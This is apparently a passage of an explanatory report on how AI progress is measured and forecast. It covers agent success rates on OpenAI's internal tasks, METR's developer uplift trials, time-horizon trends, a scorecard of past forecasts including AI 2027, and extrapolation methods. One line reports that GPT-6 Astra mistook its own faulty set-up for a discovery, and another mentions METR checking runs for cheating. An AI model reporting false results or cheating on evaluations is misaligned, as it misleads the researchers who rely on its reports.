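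OpenAI's reported success rates could be too high or too low, because an AI classifier judges whether each task succeeded and OpenAI leaves out the unclear cases. Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate. If they mostly pick tasks they expect an agent to manage, the internal success rates are higher than they would be for research work in general, and the true gap is wider than in Naam's figures.

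These differences could explain much of the gap, but their combined effect is unknown because nobody has had contractors and agents attempt the same sample of OpenAI's internal tasks.

### Experiments on people who use AI

AI can also speed up work that it cannot finish alone, so METR has run experiments on people who use it. In early 2025, AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by 19%, according to a summary titled *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*. But METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the months up to February, includes newer data suggesting that more recent models speed developers up.

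METR could no longer say how much AI sped developers up, because its randomised trial had become unreliable. Some developers refused to take part, or withheld tasks they expected AI to speed up, because they did not want to risk having to work without it. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them. The total falls from 10 hours to 7.5, so the developer works 1.33 times as fast. If the developer withholds four of the five faster tasks, METR sees a drop from 6 hours to 5.5, which is only 1.09 times as fast.

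Many developers had also begun to run several agents at once. If a task takes two hours but needs only 20 minutes of the developer's attention, its completion time no longer measures how much work the developer can do in a day.

METR's November pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids both problems. Everyone worked on the same task, so nobody could hold back the work that AI helps with most. The task was to make a script for fine-tuning a model (training it further on new data) run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant to Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5 and counted only active human time, up to eight hours.

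Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to achieve what those with Opus 4.6 did in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic released the two models only four months apart, in February and June.

The pilot does not show how much faster people are with AI than without it, because both groups used AI. Reaching the same result in 55% of the time also doesn't mean producing 1.8 times as much in a full day, since each further improvement to a script is usually harder to find. The task is scored automatically, by the script's running time, so it is more like a benchmark than like Epoch AI's office work. The pilot therefore supports the claim that gains on measurable tasks carry over to people's working speed more strongly than the claim that they carry over to tasks needing judgement.

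### Lower ability or slower growth

Critics of benchmarks often claim both that AI is worse at real work than its scores suggest and that it is improving at real work more slowly than they suggest. The first claim has strong support. Epoch AI, METR and OpenAI each found that models that had saturated or nearly saturated many tests fell well short on real or open-ended tasks. Differences in definition may explain part of the gap in OpenAI's case, but not why GPT-6 Astra mistook its own faulty set-up for a discovery.

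The evidence for slower growth is mixed. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks by October. The task length at which they succeeded 23% of the time therefore more than doubled in seven months.

METR's curve gives a rough estimate for other success rates. The table treats tasks of two to four hours as 2.8 hours long and tasks of four to eight hours as 5.7 hours long, then draws the curve through the two rates for each month:

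| Horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

At a 50% success rate, the horizon doubled about every five months, only slightly slower than on METR's tests, where recent estimates of the doubling time range from 3.6 to 4.3 months. At an 80% success rate, it barely grew, which agrees with Naam. How fast progress on real work looks therefore depends largely on how reliable the agent has to be.

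The gap between the two horizons widened because success came to depend less on a task's length. One would expect this if more of the remaining failures come from vague or impossible requests or poor judgement, which can spoil a short task as easily as a long one. However, the 80% estimates are much less certain because they extrapolate the curve to tasks far shorter than two hours, the shortest length in the data.

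Changes in what researchers delegate could also distort both trends. If researchers learned to give agents more suitable tasks, success rates would have risen even without better models. But OpenAI found that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level work, which would hold the rates down.

Other evidence also suggests that AI is weak at real work rather than slow to improve at it. METR's ratings of test designs rose within a year, and in its 2025 study, models improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner software tasks. But Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are hard to check as it has in programming and mathematics. So AI is less capable at real work than its scores suggest, and it is improving there too, but nobody has yet shown whether it is improving as fast as it is on benchmarks.

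## Forecasts and what happened

Extending a trend is a way of forecasting, and enough forecasts of AI progress have now reached their target dates to show how well people forecast it.

The oldest forecasts come from a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, started in August 2021. Professional forecasters predicted the best AI scores on MATH, MMLU and two vision tests for each June from 2022 to 2025. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 people, some of them specialists and others superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting world events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the predictions whose deadlines have passed. The website AI Digest asked 421 volunteers to predict AI progress in 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*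 compares their answers with the results.

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In its scenario, AI automates coding and then reaches superintelligence, both in 2027. The group graded its early predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scores a range of later forecasts, including Todd's own. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits a forecast Cotra had made less than two months earlier.

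| Forecaster | Made | Prediction | Result | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's forecasters | August 2021 | 12.7% on MATH in June 2022 | 50.3% | Too low |
| Steinhardt's forecasters | August 2021 | 57.1% on MMLU in June 2022 | 67.5% | Too low |
| Steinhardt's forecasters | August 2021 | 70.4% on pictures altered to fool classifiers, June 2022 | 66.6% | Too high |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | 2.3% chance of AI gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Gold in July 2025 | Too low |
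| Specialists | 2022 | 8.6% chance of the same | Gold in July 2025 | Too low |
| Over 1,000 AI researchers | December 2024 | AI solves a famous open mathematics problem around 2054 | September 2026 | Too late |
| AI Digest's volunteers | Around January 2025 | 88% on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025 | 80.9% | Too high |
| AI Digest's volunteers | Around January 2025 | 62% on Cybench (hacking contests) | 82% | Too low |
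| AI Digest's volunteers | Around January 2025 | 40% on FrontierMath | 40.7% | About right |
| AI Digest's volunteers | Around January 2025 | $16 billion annualised revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $30.4 billion | Too low |
| AI Digest's volunteers | Around January 2025 | 2% of Americans name technology as the country's top problem | 0.6% | Too high |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Too high |
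| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | Leading AI company worth $500 billion in June 2025 | October 2025 | Too early |
| Todd | August 2025 | 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 | Too low |
| Cotra | January 2026 | 50% time horizon of 24 hours at the end of 2026 | About 40 hours by September | Too low |

### Which way the errors ran

Most errors in forecasting test scores were underestimates of how fast AI would improve. The exceptions in the table are SWE-bench Verified and the altered pictures. Forecasts of AI's effects in the world erred in both directions. Forecasters greatly underestimated revenue but overestimated public concern, and *AI 2027* predicted that company valuations would rise sooner than they did.

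General caution about technology doesn't explain the low AI forecasts, because the same groups were too optimistic about climate technology in the 2022 tournament. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and specialists expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

Counting each miss separately overstates the evidence. Superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to four AI results in that tournament, on MATH, MMLU, a reading test called QuALITY and the Olympiad. Better language models produced all four, so a forecaster who misjudged language models would get all four wrong.

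The date a forecast comes due can also affect whether it looks too high or too low. On 30 June 2022, the day Steinhardt's first forecasts came due, Google published a score of 50% for Minerva on MATH. The previous record was about 7%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high had it come due a day earlier.

Steinhardt (2023) reports in *AI forecasting two years in* that the best MATH score a year later was 69.6%, close to the middle of Steinhardt's forecast. Steinhardt ranked the public forecasting site Metaculus about level with that forecast, followed by the tournament's AI specialists, its superforecasters and then the contest's professionals. The professionals had a month longer than Metaculus and could read Steinhardt's published reasoning. But Metaculus only narrowly beat chance on another set of AI questions, which Open Philanthropy analysed, so a good result on two tests is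 weak evidence of lasting skill.

Across all 38 questions that have come due from the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better than a simple program that extended the current trend. Many of those questions concerned quantities that change slowly, which suit such a program, but it would have completely failed to predict Minerva's results.

The volunteers who made forecasts for 2025 predicted test scores much more accurately. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, so they were more inclined than most people to expect fast progress. But those who expected this to happen later forecast the benchmarks about as well, so that inclination may not explain their accuracy. They also had news of OpenAI's o3, announced around the time of the survey, which raised the best reported FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%.

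Forecasters' predictions for Cybench were far off, partly because many of them wrongly thought AI developers would avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of more scrutiny.

The forecasts for 2026 were furthest off in mathematics. Todd had put the chance of AI solving a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize questions by the end of 2027 at 7%. He had also expected a wider gap between AI's ability to solve hard problems with known answers and its ability to produce new insights. The FrontierMath miss may be slightly exaggerated, because Epoch AI later corrected the test in ways that nobody could have allowed for in 2025.

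Some people expected faster progress than occurred. Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* of having seen reasonable arguments for an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025. METR originally estimated GPT-5's time horizon that month at 2 hours 17 minutes.

### Money, parties and weddings

Revenue is the clearest case of a real-world effect that forecasters underestimated. Many of AI Digest's volunteers assumed it would double or triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July, according to Todd. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies may prove too high.

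Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right.

The errors in Cotra's forecasts for 2026 were uneven. In January, Cotra gave AI an 80% chance of being able to organise a child's birthday party by the end of the year, a 20% chance of managing a wedding with 100 guests, and a 20% chance of writing a paper good enough for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal.

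By August, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra judged that AI had done mathematics of that standard, though it might not have been able to explain the work well enough to publish. Nobody had documented an AI-run birthday party, and the wedding was still far off. Overall, milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than Cotra had predicted, but the tasks had been chosen partly because they were easy to specify, which favours AI.

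Broader predictions have a mixed record too. The State of AI Report, a yearly review, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* grades a widely read 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expected secret algorithms to give American companies a lasting lead. It marks this prediction wrong because Chinese models were only three to six months behind in June 2026.

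### *AI 2027* and its authors' later forecasts

The AI Futures Project grades its scenario by pace, where 1 means events are on schedule and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast as predicted. For example, the valuation in the table took about six months to reach instead of two, which is a pace of about one third.

In February 2026 the group estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the forecast pace. A simple average of the 15 numerical predictions gives 75%, but seven of them concern computing power, which was mostly on schedule and so raises the average. By August the estimate was 70% to 90%, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

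The scenario was about right on OpenAI's revenue and on the spread of useful but unreliable coding agents. It put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the real lead was two months at most. It also had the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but there was no sign of this.

Progress can keep pace with a scenario's steepening curve at first and fall behind it later. In February, METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central version of the scenario. That version reaches about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. If GPT-6 Astra had a 50% horizon of about 40 hours in September, METR's usual ratio between the two horizons implies an 80% horizon of only 7 to 10 hours.

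The authors' own expectations have moved back and forth:

| Date | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI automates coding | March 2027 in the scenario, though co-author Eli Lifland's median was 2030 |
| December 2025 | AI automates coding | A new model gives dates three to five years later than the old one |
| April 2026 | AI automates coding | Co-author Daniel Kokotajlo's median moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
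| August 2026 | AI replaces the best human AI researchers | Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | AI replaces the best human AI researchers | All the authors of the update expect this during 2027 |

The December delay came largely from lower estimates of how much AI would speed up research before it had fully automated coding, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) then moved their dates earlier, partly because METR's revised task set gave a faster trend and partly because of results for new models. The November shift followed METR's report on Anthropic. A few measurements from one organisation therefore explain much of the change in these forecasts.

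### Four ways to forecast a score

The simplest way to forecast scores is to extend a straight line through past ones. This can work over a short period, but the line eventually passes 100%, and it doesn't capture how scores often rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again.

A logistic curve has that S-shape. To use one, a forecaster converts each score *p* to its log-odds, ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), fits a straight line to the results, and converts the line back to scores. On FrontierMath, the best score rose from 2% in November 2024 to 40.7% in December 2025. The log-odds rose from −3.9 to −0.4, or by 3.5 in 13 months. Another nine months at that rate would add 2.4 and bring the log-odds to about 2.1, a score of 89%.

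The next table applies both methods to three tests, using only two earlier scores each time. A careful forecaster would use more, but two are enough to show how the methods fail:

| Test and date | Scores used | Straight line | Logistic curve | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2023 | 6.9% (August 2021), 50.3% (June 2022) | 100% | 95% | 69.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified, December 2025 | 33% (August 2024), 71.7% (December 2024) | 188% | over 99% | 80.9% |
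| FrontierMath, September 2026 | 2% (November 2024), 40.7% (December 2025) | 67% | 89% | 94% |

The logistic curve predicted progress on FrontierMath well. On the other two tests, both methods extrapolated from a sudden jump that didn't last, so they predicted far too much progress. Epoch AI doubts that faulty questions explain why scores on SWE-bench Verified stopped rising near 80%.

Fitting a logistic curve is even harder for time horizons, because nobody knows where growth would level off. METR does not fit one, since small differences in the early data would lead to very different ceilings.

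A third method is to forecast a combined index such as the ECI, then convert the result into a score on a particular test. In the earlier example, a model with an ability of 150 scores 50% on the hard test. If the best model's ability starts at 150 and the index rises by 15 points a year, the top score will be 82% after one year and 95% after two. At the pre-2024 pace of about 8 points a year, it will be 69% after one year and 83% after two.

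This forecasting method uses evidence from many tests, so one odd result matters less. But it fails if the overall pace of progress changes, or if models are unusually bad at the skill being tested, as they were at reading clocks. It also needs some results from the test being forecast, because the difficulty of a new test is unknown.

The fourth method accounts for AI speeding up AI research. The AI Futures Project's model starts with effective compute, estimates how much coding and research AI can do at each level, and calculates how much that work speeds up the growth of effective compute.

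A made-up example shows why such models give extreme results. Suppose the ECI rises by 15 points in the first year, and each 15-point gain makes research 1.4 times as fast. The next three gains take 8.6, 6.1 and 4.4 months, so all four take 31 months instead of the 48 they would take at a constant pace, and the index becomes infinite in month 42. If each gain makes research only 1.2 times as fast, this happens in month 72. Nothing real becomes infinite, so the model must fail before then. If the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough, research may not accelerate at all.

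The AI Futures Project also uses a simpler model to forecast when AI will automate coding. It takes the number of times faster AI makes software engineers, subtracts 1, and assumes that the remainder doubles at a steady rate. In August, Kokotajlo's estimates were a speed-up of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and a speed-up of 20 when AI can replace the engineers. The remainder has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Changing one estimate at a time moves the date by up to a year:

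| Speed-up in August 2026 | Doubling time | Date of a 20-fold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2 times | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 1.2 times | 5 months | May 2029 |

The inputs come largely from employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them, and those may be too high.

### Extending the time horizon by a year

The time horizon is easier to extrapolate than a test score because it has no maximum. After *d* days,

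future horizon = current horizon × 2^(*d* ÷ doubling time)

In spring 2026, METR estimated that the early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. At the long-run doubling time of 196 days, the horizon would grow 3.6 times in a year, from 16 hours to about 58. At the post-2023 doubling time of 130.8 days, it would grow 6.9 times, to about 111 hours.

The starting value is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours:

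| Horizon in spring 2026 | Spring 2027, doubling every 196 days | Spring 2027, doubling every 131 days |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 31 hours | 59 hours |
| 16 hours | 58 hours | 111 hours |
| 55 hours | 200 hours | 381 hours |

The results range from less than one working week to more than nine. Over one year, the choice of starting value changes the result by a factor of 6.5, and the choice of doubling time changes it by a factor of 1.9. The doubling time becomes the larger source of error only after nearly three years.

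The faster trend has been more accurate so far. Extending it to September gives a horizon of about 36 hours, and extending the slower one gives about 27, compared with the reported 40 or so. But Nguyen and Fithian's warning that longer tasks may not follow the trend applies to both projections.

Extrapolating from a single jump is much riskier. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an April 2026 post, estimated Mythos Preview's horizon at 87 hours from its lead on Anthropic's index. The post then calculated that a horizon doubling every month would reach 11,136 hours (87 × 2⁷), or more than five years of work, by the end of the year. It called this unlikely and considered Mythos Preview a probable outlier. The horizon reported in September was 40 hours, less than half the post's starting estimate.

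### New models every few months

A year's forecast now has to allow for many more releases than it did in 2023, but whole version numbers hide most of the change:

| Company | Main versions | Months between them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 (March 2023), GPT-5 (August 2025), GPT-6 (September 2026) | 29, 13 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 (July 2023), Claude 3 (early 2024), Claude 4 (May 2025), Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | about 8, 15, 13 |
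| Google | Gemini 1 (December 2023), Gemini 2 (December 2024), Gemini 3 (November 2025), Gemini 4 (October 2026) | 12, 11, 11 |

Only OpenAI clearly sped up the release of its main versions, but the models in between became much more frequent. OpenAI released GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo eight months apart in 2023. In 2026 it released GPT-5.4 in March, GPT-5.5 in April, GPT-5.6 in July, GPT-6 in September and GPT-6.2 in November. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and Mythos Preview two months after that. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro three months after Gemini 3 Pro.

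Leads on the ECI also became shorter. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 led for a year and that the next-longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months. A one-year forecast made in 2023 could therefore cover a period with a single leading model, while one made now would likely cover about four or more.

Frequent releases also help forecasters by providing more data points and making huge jumps between them, like Minerva's, less likely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent forecasting tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away, which would show sooner who forecasts well.

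Public measurements take time to catch up. METR's roughly 1,000 runs per model should in theory take a day, but with repairs, reruns and checks for cheating, the whole process takes at least one or two weeks. Publication can take longer:

| Model | Release or announcement | Added to METR's chart | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 3 February 2026 | 11 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 20 February 2026 | 2 weeks |
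| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 5 weeks |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 8 May 2026 | 4 weeks |

At a doubling time of 131 days, the frontier advances by a factor of 1.5 in 11 weeks. METR also skipped some models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Harder tests could lengthen the delays. On MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, models rebuild existing programs from scratch and may work for weeks on one attempt.

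Unreleased models add a further delay. OpenAI announced o3 four months before releasing it. An outsider forecasting AI's mathematical ability in September 2026 lacked the most important evidence, because OpenAI did not publish most of its new results until October.

### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues revised their forecast and now expect a superhuman AI researcher during 2027. By this they mean an AI so capable that a company would rather keep it and dismiss all its human researchers than have the best human researchers in the world without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

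The main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%, even in their most aggressive forecast.

Their full model, adjusted to match the 1.7, gives a median date of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. Simpler methods give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. One extrapolates from a steady rise in AI's research judgement, and another from employees' reports of how much faster AI makes them.

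These methods agree, but they are less independent than they seem, because several rely on Anthropic's data or on METR's report about the company. METR's range also goes as low as 1.3 times the old pace, which would leave much less of a speed-up to explain.

Other forecasts cover a far wider range, though most predate the November evidence:

| Forecaster | Made | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | 2022 | 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists |
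| Specialists in the same tournament | 2022 | 9% chance of the same |
| Todd | Spring 2026 | Something like AGI in three to four years if trends continue, or one to two if they accelerate |
| *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* | April 2026 | Roughly even odds that AI can automate all AI research before 2028 |
| Brendan Halstead, AI Futures Project | August 2026 | 60% chance that AI automates coding by January 2030, and 80% by January 2035 |

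The gaps between the rows are partly due to differences in how the milestones are defined. Halstead also co-wrote the November revision, which shows how quickly a careful forecast can become outdated.

Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 comes due within months. Ryan Greenblatt set out a precise version of it in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* and gave that version about a 6% chance of coming true.
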